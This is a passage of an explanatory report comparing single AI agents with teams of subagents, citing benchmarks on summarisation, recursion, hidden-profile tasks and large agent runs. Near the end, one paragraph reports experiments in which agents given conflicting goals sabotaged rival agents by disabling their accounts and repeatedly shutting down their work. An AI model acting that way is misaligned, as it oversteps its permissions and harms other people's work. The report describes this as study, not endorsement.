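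1. A program cuts the text into parts that fit in a window.
2. Workers summarise all the parts at the same time.
3. Another worker summarises the summaries. If there are too many for one window, several workers do this in stages.

For the railway, 200 workers could each read 250 submissions, or 100,000 tokens, and return a 1,000-token summary. The lead agent then reads 200,000 tokens instead of 20 million. The whole job uses only slightly more tokens than one full reading, and because the workers read at the same time, it takes about as long as reading one part and then the summaries.

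A 1,000-token summary of 250 submissions has room for four tokens on each. If the submissions arrive in random order, there is an 80 per cent chance that the ten about bats go to ten different workers. Each of those workers sees one odd remark among 250 submissions and has good reason to leave it out, and its summary would still be fair. If each has a one in ten chance of mentioning the remark, the lead agent receives no mention of bats 35 per cent of the time, one mention 39 per cent of the time, and two or more, the first hint of a pattern, 26 per cent of the time.

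Singhal and colleagues tested something similar inside a single model, using a form of attention that processes each document separately and lets only the question and answer draw on all of them. This made almost no difference on single-pass tasks. On the harder tasks, it lowered the model's performance by 27 per cent at 2,000 tokens and 66 per cent at 32,000.

Rose, Laws and colleagues (2026), in *APWA*, have run map-reduce on a much larger scale. Their system has one manager, which plans the work, and up to thousands of workers, which do not communicate with each other. It summarised Edward Gibbon's *The History of the Decline and Fall of the Roman Empire* at four levels of detail. The book is about 10.5 megabytes, or roughly 2.5 million tokens, which was too long for a single model to read directly. The job used more than 2,500 agents at once, took four to six minutes and cost $2 to $7,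 depending on the models.

The summaries were less impressive than the speed. Rose and colleagues scored each summary by how many words it shared with reference summaries, and the best arrangement scored 0.395 out of 1 on Gibbon. This score can't show whether a rare but important fact survived. On *Romeo and Juliet*, which fits easily in one context window, a single model scored 0.433 in 19 seconds and the team scored 0.424 in 157 seconds, so dividing a short text brought no benefit.

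A better manager helped more than better workers. With GPT-5.4 mini in both roles, the Gibbon summaries scored 0.207 and cost $5.24. Replacing only the manager with the full GPT-5.4 raised the score to 0.370 and the cost to $6.57. With the full model as manager and the cheaper GPT-5.4 nano as workers, the score rose to 0.395 and the cost fell to $3.09, the kind of saving Babbage found in pin-making.

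### Reading in sequence with notes

A single agent can also read the parts one after another, using compaction to turn what it has read into notes before it starts the next part. This takes about as much computation as one full reading plus the notes, but 200 parts take about 200 times as long as one because none are read in parallel.

Unlike separate workers, the agent can recognise a repeat and start counting if the bats are in its notes when a second submission mentions them. But it rewrites the notes 199 times. If each rewrite has a 99 per cent chance of keeping an item, an item from the first part has only a 14 per cent chance of reaching the end. Raising the chance per rewrite to 99.9 per cent increases this to 82 per cent.

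In *You don't need long context*, Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) tested note-taking with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They limited the agents to windows of 8,000 to 48,000 tokens on six sets of long jobs, such as repairing software. Accuracy ranged from 3.7 points worse to 5.6 points better than with the full history. In one software test, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 82.4 per cent of the problems when it had to start a new window after every action, compared with 84.4 per cent with its full history.

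These results are weaker evidence than they appear. In that software test, half of GPT-5.6 Sol's runs with full history never exceeded 18,000 tokens, so many of the jobs needed little context.

Belcak and colleagues also tested long documents by storing each one in a file, from which the agent could read selected passages, instead of putting it in the window. GPT-5.6 Sol scored between 1 and 31 points higher this way on seven tests. Opus 4.5 scored between 0.4 points lower and 40 points higher, though some of its largest gains probably came from documents too long for its 200,000-token window. Agents typically took hardly any notes, and the amount they read barely grew with the length of the document, so the tests mostly measured searching. The results suggest that many questions about long documents depend on only a small part of the text, but not that an agent can take in 20 million tokens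 through notes.

Compaction can drop a detail that later matters, so Belcak and colleagues recommend saving the complete history in a file that the agent can search.

### Models that call themselves

A Recursive Language Model lets the model decide how to divide the text, and uses a program to hand out the parts:

1. The system stores the whole text outside the window and tells the model only basic facts about it, such as its length and how it begins.
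2. The model writes code that searches the text or cuts it up.
3. The code can call the model again on any piece, as often as necessary, and store the answers.
4. The model sees only a short extract of the results and decides what to do next.
5. The process ends when the code stores a final answer.

A few lines of code could send all 50,000 railway submissions to a cheap model, prompt it to list the concerns in each, and save the replies. A lead agent without such code would have to write out every assignment itself.

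Zhang, Kraska and Khattab compared several methods on four kinds of task, using GPT-5 and giving most of the smaller jobs to the cheaper GPT-5 mini. The first column below covers questions about large programs, and the second covers the 1,000 documents described above. In the third, the model must classify nearly every entry in a list and combine the results. In the fourth, it must find all pairs of entries that meet certain conditions. Scores are out of 100.

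| Method | Program code | 1,000 documents | Classifying entries | Finding pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 24 | 0 | 44 | 0.1 |
| Keyword search | 22 | 51 | 38 | 25 |
| Reading with repeated summaries | 58 | 70.5 | 46 | 0.1 |
| Coding agent with the text in a file | 64 | 94 | 52 | 5 |
| Recursive model, no calls to copies | 58 | 88 | 36 | 44 |
| Recursive model, one level of calls | 62 | 91 | 56 | 58 |
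| Recursive model, three levels | 58 | 92 | 58 | 76 |

Calling copies of the model made little difference when the answer was in a few places, but a large difference when nearly every entry mattered. The lists of pairs were 32,000 tokens long and fitted easily in GPT-5's window, yet GPT-5 alone scored close to zero. Dividing the work therefore helped on this task for a reason other than window size.

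Recursion with one level of calls answered questions about the 1,000 documents for an average of 99 cents each, less than the $1.50 or more it would cost for GPT-5 mini to read them all. But some runs went off course and cost far more than usual. The comparison with repeated summaries is a little unfair, because the much weaker GPT-5 nano wrote those summaries.

A model needs skill to benefit from delegation. When Qwen3-Coder, an open model, used two levels of calls instead of one, its score on classifying entries fell from 48 to 26. It often made errors in its code, and extra levels gave those errors more chances to spread.

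Training can improve this skill. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, trained the open model Qwen3.8-27B mainly on examples of how to direct this kind of work. Its average score on eight long-text tests rose from 46.1 to 58.5, while it used about half as many tokens. It called other copies of itself in 97 per cent of its runs, up from 43 per cent. The training examples had different content from the tests but imitated their structure, so the gain may be smaller on unfamiliar work. Training on short versions of other tasks raised the average by only 2.4 points.

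The trained model also attempted chains of four tasks, in which it had to solve each before seeing the next. It completed 55 per cent of the chains. When a hint suggested passing the remaining tasks to a fresh copy, it completed only 47 per cent, but after training in how to do this it completed 78 per cent. Telling an agent to delegate without training it to do so may therefore make its work worse.

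### Shared tables and files

Workers can also write their findings to a shared file or database outside any worker's context window. They must agree on what to record and keep the entries consistent. Anyone who reads only these entries will miss findings that didn't fit the agreed format.

If workers first reduce every submission to a few rows of facts, ordinary programs can do much of the comparing. Using Claude Fable 5.2 to compare all the railway submissions two at a time would mean reading a trillion tokens and cost about $8 million. Packing many submissions into each window, so that every pair shares a window at least once, takes only 780 windows and costs about $6,000, but a model would then have to find the right pair among about three million in each window. A program can compare 1.25 billion pairs of rows for almost nothing.

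Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *LongHarness Bench*, tested a similar problem. They gave models 700 memos, 15 of which conflicted with facts in other memos. For example, one memo might say that Ms Lee teaches algebra, another that she teaches on Monday at nine, and a third that the algebra teacher works on Friday at two. An answer counted only if it named all 15 and no others. In a second task, the models had to find all the pairs of programs that did the same thing, among 200 programs. These are the results for GPT-5.6 Sol, with the average cost per attempt:

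| Method | Conflicting memos | Cost | Matching programs | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading everything at once | 44% | $1.17 | 44% | $0.78 |
| Search by embeddings | 6% | $2.77 | 52% | $2.68 |
| Recursive model | 92% | $7.23 | 2% | $7.86 |
| One agent with files and scripts | 100% | $0.58 | 42% | $1.34 |

On the memos, the agent with scripts was the most accurate and the cheapest. It collected the facts in a table and wrote a program to combine them. Embedding search did badly because it finds texts on similar subjects, whether or not they conflict. On the programs, though, similarity was a useful first clue. The recursive model sorted the programs into broad groups by purpose, but was left with too many near-matches to check.

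The memo result is encouraging for cases like the salesman in Leeds and the engineer in Osaka. If one column held promised delivery dates and another held expected test dates, a program would find the conflict immediately. But someone has to think of those columns before the reading starts, or the text has to be read again. Columns are easier to choose for the memos, which stated definite relationships such as who teaches what, than they would be for ordinary business email.

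### Subagents and what they need to know

Subagents leave more room in the lead agent's context window, but each may have to read the same background. If each of the 200 workers reading railway submissions needs a 2,000-token briefing, the briefings add 400,000 tokens, or 2 per cent of the reading. If each job were only 2,000 tokens long, the same briefing would double the number of tokens each worker reads.

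Piriyakulkij, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off in *Subagents vs Agent Skills*. An agent skill is a package of instructions for one kind of job, such as editing a PDF. The main agent can load the instructions into its own window, or a subagent can follow them in a separate one. On 64 long tasks, subagents reduced the peak context length (the most text in any one window) in more than 80 per cent of cases for stronger models such as GPT-5.3 Codex. But total token use rose substantially, because subagents needed information that the main agent already had.

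Subagents were more accurate only when each package stated what the worker must receive and return. With ordinary packages written by people, loading the instructions into the main window worked as well or better. The advantage of subagents grew when the researchers filled the main window with descriptions of irrelevant tools. However, an AI system had written the better packages using records of successful attempts at the same tasks, which someone dividing a new job doesn't have.

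A lead agent can also tell a subagent too much. *AOrchestra* (2026) compared three kinds of briefing on 50 questions from GAIA, a test for AI assistants. Subagents did best when the lead agent selected the relevant parts of its history for them. Those that received only a task lacked important details, while those that received the whole history had to deal with a lot of irrelevant text.

### When the lead agent is the bottleneck

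A lead agent has the same kind of window as its workers. Listing the 50,000 railway submissions, at 20 tokens for each number and title, would fill a million-token window. In tests by Rose and colleagues, the rival system Magentic-One tried to page through a list of more than 2,500 pieces of Gibbon. It used over 6.5 million tokens and ran out of time after 30 minutes. Rose and colleagues estimate that a lead agent that has to follow every worker can manage tens or hundreds of them at most.

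Their own manager writes one template, such as "summarise this chapter", and ordinary software makes a copy for each row of a table. The manager sees the column names and can query the table, but doesn't have to read every row. This removes most of the work of assigning tasks. The method suits jobs whose parts are independent, since the workers can't consult each other.

*LLMs as Firmware Experts* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes the lead agent as a "capacity bottleneck" in inspections of the software inside devices such as routers. In its system, any agent can split its task and create subagents, so no single agent has to plan everything. Agents in different branches can't message each other, but they publish findings in a shared store that others can search. This could connect two distant discoveries if each agent recorded its own in a form the other would recognise.

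Lead agents also make management mistakes. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) describes programming jobs in which some lead agents waited for every investigation to finish before starting the main work, while others delegated so much that they missed the deadline. One assumed that a subagent had two hours when the whole job had 40 minutes. When a subagent failed to finish its work, some lead agents neither retried the work nor took it over. Failures to pass on or preserve context made up only 9.3 per cent of the problems identified.

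*OrchBench* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2026) concludes from simulated projects of up to 1,000 tasks that preserving important information matters more than adding agents. This is plausible, but the simulator halves the quality of any result that a plan fails to pass on, so the conclusion is partly built into its design. The simulator's scores agreed fairly well with real runs for six planning models (a correlation of 0.82), but leaving out one of the six reduced the correlation to 0.42.

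### Rules for dividing a large reading job

The railway example suggests several rules for a team that has to read everything.

One method is to count the concerns before summarising the submissions. If a submission raises three concerns on average, the workers can record them in a table of 150,000 rows, which a program can count without using any model's context window. Different workers will describe the same concern in different words, such as "bats" and "protected wildlife". If there are 5,000 different labels of ten tokens each, they total only 50,000 tokens, so one model can read them all and merge those that mean the same thing. The final count then lists bats as a concern with ten supporters, and officials can decide whether that is enough to matter.

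Each row should also keep a link to its source, in this case the submission number. Anyone who doubts the claim about bats can then read all ten original submissions (about 4,000 tokens) instead of asking the workers to remember them. Links also help when answering a later question requires a detail that nobody recorded.

Counting doesn't measure importance, since one engineer's warning that a bridge is too weak may matter more than a thousand complaints about the noise. Workers should therefore flag items that are rare or don't fit the table. If each of the 200 workers flags up to ten items, at 50 tokens per item, the flags take up at most 100,000 tokens. If flagging raises a worker's chance of reporting the bats from one in ten to one in two, the chance that the lead agent receives at least two reports rises from 26 per cent to almost 99 per cent.

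Someone should re-read a random sample to check the workers. Re-reading 500 submissions adds only 1 per cent to the cost, and if workers have misreported one submission in twenty, the sample should contain about 25 errors. Sampling is a poor way to discover rare concerns, however, because a sample of 500 has only about a 10 per cent chance of including any of the ten submissions about bats.

Finally, the work should be split so that few questions span more than one worker's share, as in Crémer's account of how firms should group their units. If people near the tunnel wrote most of the submissions about bats, sorting by postcode would send those submissions to one or two workers, who could see the pattern for themselves. Sorting by postcode would still scatter concerns such as wheelchair access, which people raise all along the route. A second full reading, with the submissions sorted by subject,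 would bring these concerns together and cost another $160.

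## Controlled comparisons of one worker with several

A team that follows these rules to read 50,000 submissions might still do worse than one agent with a good script. The direct test is to give the same job to one worker and to several. Psychologists did this with people long before it was possible with AI.

### When people pool what they know

In 1985 Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of four students to choose the best of three candidates for student president. They distributed the facts so that no member could see who was best, an arrangement now called a hidden profile. In a simplified version, the best candidate has eight merits and a rival has four. Each member reads about all four of the rival's merits but only two of the best candidate's, and each gets a different two. Everyone therefore starts the discussion preferring the rival, although the group together has all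 the facts.

When every member had read all the facts, 83 per cent of the groups chose the best candidate, compared with fewer than a quarter when the facts were scattered among members. Lu, Yuan and McLeod found the same pattern in a 2012 review of 65 studies: groups with scattered facts were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members had all the facts.

This is partly because a fact that more members know has more chances to come up. If each member has a 30 per cent chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact that all four know comes up 76 per cent of the time, and a fact that only one knows comes up 30 per cent of the time. The members could have passed on the missing merits in a few sentences, but, like the salesman in Leeds, they didn't know which of their facts the others lacked.

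Groups do better on problems with many connected parts. Almaatouq and colleagues (2021) had 1,200 people assign students to dormitory rooms under rules about who could live near whom, and made the problem harder by adding students, rooms and rules. On the hard versions, but not the easy ones, groups of three were as fast as the fastest person working alone and earned more points per minute than the most efficient one. The best individuals still found better solutions than the groups. Points per minute also overstates a group's efficiency, because three people are working in each of those minutes. A group of three that earns points one and a half times as fast as one person uses twice as much labour per point.

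### One agent or several on the same budget

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison with AI. They combined nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with five ways of organising agents and six sets of tasks. One model was withdrawn before they could run it on two of the sets, which left 260 configurations. The five arrangements were a lone agent, independent agents whose answers a program simply joined, a lead agent with subagents, a group of equals who debated, and a mixture of the last two. All had the same tools and instructions.

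The table shows average success rates for three of the arrangements. A few figures are calculated from the percentage changes that Kim and colleagues report.

| Tasks | One agent | Independent agents | Lead agent with subagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 63% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 56% | 62% |
| Web research | 32% | 21% | 32% |
| Fixing software | 52% | 44% | 51% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% | 28% |
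| Planning in a crafting game | 57% | 17% | 28% |

Compared with a single agent, the results range from a gain of 80.8 per cent on financial analysis to a loss of 70.0 per cent on planning. In the financial tasks, one subagent could study regulation and the news, another the company's filings and a third its operations, and the lead agent combined their findings. A single agent had to study these one after another and covered each thinly.

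In the crafting game, a lone agent makes a stone wall in three moves. It looks up the recipe, puts six blocks on a grid and crafts the wall. A team split the work among three agents, with one looking up the recipe, one checking the stores and one crafting. Giving the first two jobs to separate agents was pointless, because looking up a recipe is instant and every agent could see the stores.

Averaged over all the teams and tasks, the change was −0.3 per cent, but it would be about −15 per cent without the financial tasks and about +10 per cent without the planning tasks.

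The budgets were nominally equal, averaging 4,800 tokens of reasoning per task. The match can't have been exact, because lone agents succeeded about as often as teams with a lead agent but had three times as many successes per token. The budget was also less than 1 per cent of a modern context window. The study is good evidence about coordination overhead, but it can't show what happens when a task is too big to fit in one agent's context window.

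A small fixed budget is also hard on large teams. Kim and colleagues found that the number of turns, T, grew with the number of agents, n, roughly as

T = 2.72·(n + 0.5)^1.724

This gives about 24 turns for three agents and 157 for ten. If ten agents shared 4,800 tokens, each turn would have about 30 tokens, barely enough for a sentence.

### How far to trust the threshold

Kim and colleagues conclude that teams stop being worthwhile once a lone agent succeeds more than about 45 per cent of the time. A team then has fewer failures to fix but the same coordination overhead. The rule held for 15 of 16 combinations of model and task in the software and command-line sets.

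The rule has exceptions. On office tasks, where the lone agent already scored 63 per cent, a team of equals that debated reached 66. On command-line tasks, the lone agent scored only 34 per cent, and adding a lead agent lowered performance. The evidence for the rule is also weaker than 260 configurations would suggest, because they come from only six sets of tasks. When Kim and colleagues allow for this, the effect that produces the threshold is no longer reliable. The finding that remains significant is that tasks which suit a lone agent tend to suit teams too, which is of little help in deciding when to use a team.

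They report that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and teams with a lead agent 4.4 times. These numbers estimate the extra work that failed coordination caused during a run, not the increase in wrong results, which was far smaller. Independent agents failed at 63 per cent of tasks and lone agents at 53 per cent, a ratio of 1.2. Teams with a lead agent failed about as often as lone agents. Having someone check the work does seem to reduce particular mistakes. For example, teams with a lead agent forgot facts established earlier less than half as often as the worst lone agents did.

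The formula that Kim and colleagues fitted explains 37 per cent of the variation in results not used to fit it (an R² of 0.373). A much simpler version, using only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, explains 36 per cent. The full formula is better at ranking arrangements than at predicting scores, and it identifies the best of the five in 87 per cent of cases.

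Kim and Liu (2026), in *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, describe an earlier version of the study, with 180 configurations on four sets of tasks and a formula that explained 51 per cent of the variation. Adding software repair and command-line work, where the arrangement of agents mattered less, lowered that figure. Kim and Liu also write that smarter models "accelerate" the need for teams, which is hard to reconcile with a threshold that better models pass on more and more tasks.

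### When the team may spend more

Companies that build teams of agents don't usually limit them to the budget of a lone agent. In June 2025 Anthropic described a research system in which a Claude Opus 4 lead agent directed Claude Sonnet 4 subagents. The system did 90.2 per cent better than Opus 4 alone on the company's own test. One task was to list the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500 share index, a job that can easily be split up by company.

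Anthropic also said that such teams used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while a lone agent used about four times as many. The team therefore used nearly four times as many tokens as the lone agent. On a separate web-browsing test, token use alone accounted for 80 per cent of the differences in performance. The team may have won mainly because it read more, and we can't know from this comparison how a lone agent with the same token allowance would have done.

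Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) is a useful comparison because it also tested lone agents at a higher, more expensive level of reasoning effort. Vals AI had two models build 50 web applications from written specifications, alone or in teams, at medium and maximum effort. In each team, a lead agent could use up to five subagents at once. An application's score was the share of its features that worked when other agents clicked through it.

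| Model and effort | Score, one agent | Score, team | Cost, one agent | Cost, team | Minutes, one agent | Minutes, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, medium | 77.6% | 84.9% | $1.22 | $3.07 | 12.4 | 11.9 |
| GPT-6 Sol, maximum | 89.0% | 90.4% | $4.82 | $8.54 | 38.4 | 27.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 91.5% | 91.2% | $4.08 | $9.10 | 20.3 | 26.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 89.8% | 93.2% | $23.77 | $122 | 74.7 | 174.1 |

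Only the first of the four differences in score is statistically significant. At medium effort, using a team raised Sol's score by 7.3 points for an extra $1.85, or about four points per dollar. Raising the lone agent's effort instead gained 11.4 points for an extra $3.60, or about three points per dollar. The team was therefore a reasonable choice for a customer who can't afford the higher effort. It also helped an agent that already scored far above the 45 per cent threshold, so that threshold does not apply to teams that are allowed to spend more. For Opus 5.5, whose lone agent scored above 91 per cent at medium effort, a team mostly added cost. Each setup ran only once, so small differences may not appear again in a repeat.

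Most of the extra money went on re-reading. At maximum effort, the subagents under Opus 5.5 read a median of 224 million tokens per application, counting text again each time the model received it. Their lead agent read 17 million, while the lone agent read 55 million. Dividing the work gave the lead less than a third as much to read, as supporters of the approach promise, but the team as a whole read about four times as much as the lone agent.

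A team can also cost more and do worse. *Do More Agents Help?* (Lin, 2026) compared six team designs, some fixed and some that evolve, with a lone agent on ten sets of tasks. All used GPT-4.1 and the same tools. Five of the six designs scored between 2.6 and 11.3 points lower than the lone agent and cost more. The sixth, the evolving design EvoAgent, scored too close to the lone agent to tell which was better. A fixed design divides every job the same way, even a job like making the stone wall. A separate system that planned its own workflow for each job scored over 20 points more than the best fixed design on the GAIA test, though that comparison was looser because the systems did not run inside the same framework.

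### Parts that have to fit together

In the same month that Anthropic described its research team, Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, advised developers not to build such teams. Its example was a copy of the mobile game Flappy Bird, where one subagent draws a background that looks like Super Mario and another makes a bird that doesn't match it. Both follow their instructions, but each makes small choices that the instructions don't cover, and the lead agent has to combine the mismatched parts. Cognition preferred one agent that works through the job in order and sees everything it has already done, with a separate model to condense the history when it gets too long.

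The two companies disagreed less than it seems, because they had different kinds of work in mind. Research is mostly reading, and two agents can read different firms' filings without interfering with each other. In programming, agents mostly write, and one agent's choices restrict the next one's.

CooperBench, a test published in January 2026, compares one AI agent with two on software tasks. Each of its more than 600 tasks requires adding two features to one program, and the features affect some of the same code. Either one agent adds both, or two agents add one each and can send each other messages. Pairs of agents using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about a quarter of the time, roughly half as often as one agent doing both jobs. Messaging took up to a fifth of the pairs' effort and reduced the number of clashing edits, but it didn't raise the success rate, because agents didn't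 do what they had said they would or misjudged what the other was doing.

Cemri and colleagues (2025) sorted the failures of several agent teams into 14 kinds, which Kim and colleagues summarise as unclear specifications, agents working at cross purposes, and poor checking of results. The list is useful for repairing a team, but it doesn't show that a lone agent would have succeeded, since it too can misread a specification or stop without checking its work.

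Some work can't be given to one agent. *AgentWorld* (2026), by Shu, Zhang and colleagues, is an online role-playing game in which 3 to 20 characters with different abilities have to cooperate over more than 50 rounds. The best model tested completed 52 per cent of the tasks. Teams failed because they lost track of shared plans or confused their roles. Most of the models were small, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 Mini.

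Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes larger groups doing both independent and connected work. For the independent work, the company gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to look for security flaws in 15 open-source programs. The agents reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided which were new and real. With Claude Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Agents that worked without contact, each on an assigned part of the code, found 21 flaws using 6.5 million.

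Per token, the cooperating group found about three times as many flaws as the separate agents. But around half of the flaws it found were in places the separate agents had not been told to search, and in the code that both examined, the two methods found flaws at about the same rate per token. The group built its own tools and some members specialised, and both may become more valuable in longer runs. The group missed nine of the 21 flaws that the separate agents found, so running both methods would catch more than either alone. Both methods divide the work, so this experiment does not compare a team with a single agent.

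For the connected kind of task, groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. Some groups received no structure, some were told which teams to form, and some had one agent appointed chief executive. The structure made little difference. All the games were bad, because they ran at unplayable speeds and their screens were hard to understand.

The models failed in different ways. Groups of 80 agents using Claude Opus 4.6 proposed 980 changes to the shared code and completed few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Agents using Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts by each keeping to their own files. Only agents using Claude Sonnet 5 shared files and still got most of their changes accepted. Writing good code and writing it with others are evidently different skills, though newer models are improving at both.

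### Facts that only one agent knows

Anthropic also gave AI groups the kind of problem that Stasser and Titus invented. Four agents each received different facts about two options, such as two job candidates, then discussed the choice and voted. Across 400 trials per model, a majority chose the better option about 85 per cent of the time in groups using Claude Mythos 5, and between 17 and 36 per cent of the time in groups using the other models. If the agents had voted at random, at least three of the four would have chosen the better option 31 per cent of the time, so groups using most models did about as well as chance or worse.

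One agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the entire loss came from splitting the facts. This is the clearest evidence in favour of using one well-informed agent, as long as it can hold the facts it needs. Teams may still be able to reduce the loss, because Mythos 5 lost much less than the others. A more capable model seems better at recognising that its own fact matters and at taking a lone dissenter seriously.

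Another weakness of agents made from one model is that they tend to make the same choices. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of the code the same name. When a group was asked to make something impressive, over half of its members chose one of the same two projects and ran into similar problems. In another trial, agents sharing a queue for computer jobs all tried to get in first by sending requests up to 30 times a second. The system accepted 117 of the 2.4 million requests it received.

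This undermines a common reason for using several workers, that they can outvote a mistake. If five workers are each right 70 per cent of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, a majority will be right 84 per cent of the time. If all five make the same mistakes, the vote is still right only 70 per cent of the time and takes five times as much work. Real copies fall between these cases, since they may have read different things. A vote among copies that have read the same text is much less useful than a vote among people.

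### One agent for everyone, or one each

In the studies described so far, the agents in each group mostly worked toward the same result. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested what happens when each agent works for a different person and those people share a limited resource. It compared these groups with a single agent serving everyone, called a coordinator, in 77 scenarios.

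In one set of scenarios, between 4 and 16 researchers wanted computing jobs run overnight on a budget too small for all of them. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64 per cent of the best possible value. Separate agents achieved 30 per cent when they could message each other and 7 per cent when they couldn't. The scores with Claude Sonnet 5 were lower but in the same order. As the groups grew, many agents did nothing. In groups of 16 using Sonnet 5, only 10 per cent of the agents acted, or fewer than two per group on average.

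In a cleaner test of splitting information, patients called a fully booked clinic with urgent problems, and an agent had to find each one a timely appointment and rebook anyone who lost theirs. Either the caller gave all the important facts at once, or the facts arrived over several calls that different agents might answer. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the coordinator succeeded 97 per cent of the time when the facts came together and 93 per cent when they were scattered. The team's success rate fell from 93 per cent to 57. Since the model and the kind of patient stayed the same, scattering the facts probably caused the drop.

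But Opus 5's team trailed its coordinator by a similar margin in both versions, for a different reason. In 80 per cent of the cases where the team failed to book a patient with scattered facts in time, at least one agent had all the facts by the end. The agents still tended to book the patient for a later day instead of moving someone else's appointment.

For four of the five models, clinic teams that could not send messages did at least as well as teams that could. The teams without messaging still had the patients' shared notes and the calendar, which may have served them better than conversation.

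Messages can also arrive too late. When groups used personal assistants to place a shared food order or book a trip, the agent completing the order had been sent the crucial request at least 94 per cent of the time, but had it in its context window when placing the order only 47 to 67 per cent of the time. Paliskara and colleagues then reran failed orders, preventing any agent from ordering until it had read its messages. With Opus 5, 73 per cent of the reruns succeeded, compared with 46 per cent when the agents simply tried again.

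Other fixes let teams beat the coordinator. In the computing scenarios, groups of four and eight with a lead agent told to rank jobs by value did better than the coordinator, but groups of sixteen did not. In the clinic, clearer instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5's team from 71 to 95 per cent, compared with 84 for the coordinator. This comparison is a little unfair, because the coordinator did not get the new instructions and might have improved too.

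The lead agent helped in the computing scenarios, although appointing a chief executive made little difference to the fantasy games. The lead had a clear goal, the most valuable jobs within the budget. In the game experiment, none of the agents had a good idea of what would make the game fun, and appointing a leader didn't give them one. Cursor, which makes a code editor, also got better results after replacing a flat group of coding agents with planners and workers.

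Better communication may not be enough when agents' goals directly conflict. Anthropic told three agents to convert the same program, each into a different language, and its instructions didn't mention the other agents. All the models it tested began sabotaging their rivals, for instance by disabling the rivals' accounts or writing scripts that repeatedly shut down their work. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of the runs ended in a truce, while most runs with Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. A single agent given all three instructions would presumably have noticed the contradiction and asked which language was wanted.

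### The advice to use fewer subagents

By late 2026, some of the companies that had promoted subagents were recommending fewer of them. In Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026), an employee reports that in several large companies a single agent often did better work than a group of specialist subagents, and often faster and at lower cost. The single agent loads instructions and tools only when it needs them. The makers of OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, gave similar advice that year.

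These companies often gave each department its own subagent, following the organisation chart. One customer had about a dozen behind a single chat service, which made replies slow and inconsistent in tone. According to KIberblick's *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (2026), a German report on the same article, details were lost at each handover, and departments tested their own subagents but nobody tested the combined result. One unnamed customer found a single agent about twice as fast.

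Anthropic bases this advice on experience with cases it chose, and it has published no scores. Still, Anthropic has little commercial reason to exaggerate, since it charges by the token and subagents use more tokens. The advice also applies to a particular situation, such as a customer wanting a refund for a late parcel. This is one problem involving both billing and delivery, and the relevant records are short, so splitting it between two departments' agents adds a handover and saves neither agent much reading.

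Anthropic would keep subagents when a single agent measurably gets worse as its context fills, when tasks can run in parallel and their working notes can be discarded afterwards, or when one agent struggles to choose among its tools or has contradictory instructions. This fits the earlier comparison of subagents with packages of skills, in which subagents were more accurate only when someone had specified exactly what each should receive and return.

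### Which jobs reward dividing

Difficulty is a poor guide to whether a job should be divided. Kim and colleagues rated tasks for complexity on a scale from 0 to 1. Financial analysis scored 0.41 and planning 0.42, yet teams made their largest gain on financial analysis and suffered their largest loss on planning. Teams did worse on planning because its steps more often had to wait for one another.

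Waiting also limits how much time a team can save. The computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that if a share s of a job has to be done in order, n workers need at least

s + (1 − s)/n

of the time that one worker would take. Suppose a job takes one agent ten hours. If a fifth of it has to be done in order, ten agents can finish in 2.8 hours. If four fifths has to be done in order, they need 8.2 hours, and that is before they spend any time coordinating.

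Whether copies of an agent help also depends on why it fails alone. They can help if it runs out of time or covers too little ground, as they did with financial analysis. If it lacks a method for solving the problem, its copies probably lack one too. A buyer should also compare the team with the same agent working alone on the team's budget. A lone GPT-6 Sol agent using more reasoning built better than the team did, though the team was a cheaper way to improve results.

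Teams are a safer choice when anyone can check a result. An agent that finds a security flaw can demonstrate it, so the others don't have to trust its judgement. In a hidden profile task, the agent with the decisive fact has to persuade three others who agree with each other, and it can't show them anything that settles the matter at once.

The argument about limited minds most clearly predicts that a team will win when a job is too large for one context window, but none of these comparisons tests that directly. The nearest evidence comes from the earlier test with 1,000 documents, which together were too long for GPT-5's window. A lone agent that kept them in a file did at least as well as one that called on copies of itself. Each answer depended on only a few documents, so size alone did not make a team necessary.

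The company with 10,000 employees has both kinds of work. Searching a day's messages for customer complaints is easy to divide, since one complaint seldom changes the meaning of another. The delivery schedule is harder to split up because a test date in Osaka can invalidate a promise made in Leeds. If the readers recorded every date they found, and each employee mentioned one a day, the day's list would have 10,000 entries, or 300,000 tokens at 30 tokens each. One agent could read the whole list before deciding what to tell the customer.

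## Reports from large runs with hundreds or thousands of AI agents

The largest groups in those comparisons had 80 agents. In the second half of 2026, AI companies described runs with up to 10,000 agents on jobs that would probably have taken a single agent years.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines

Around 1637 Pierre de Fermat claimed that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, in 129 pages. Mathematicians later wanted a version in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check line by line. A Lean version is far longer because it has to include the obvious steps that people skip and the earlier results that nobody has yet put into Lean.

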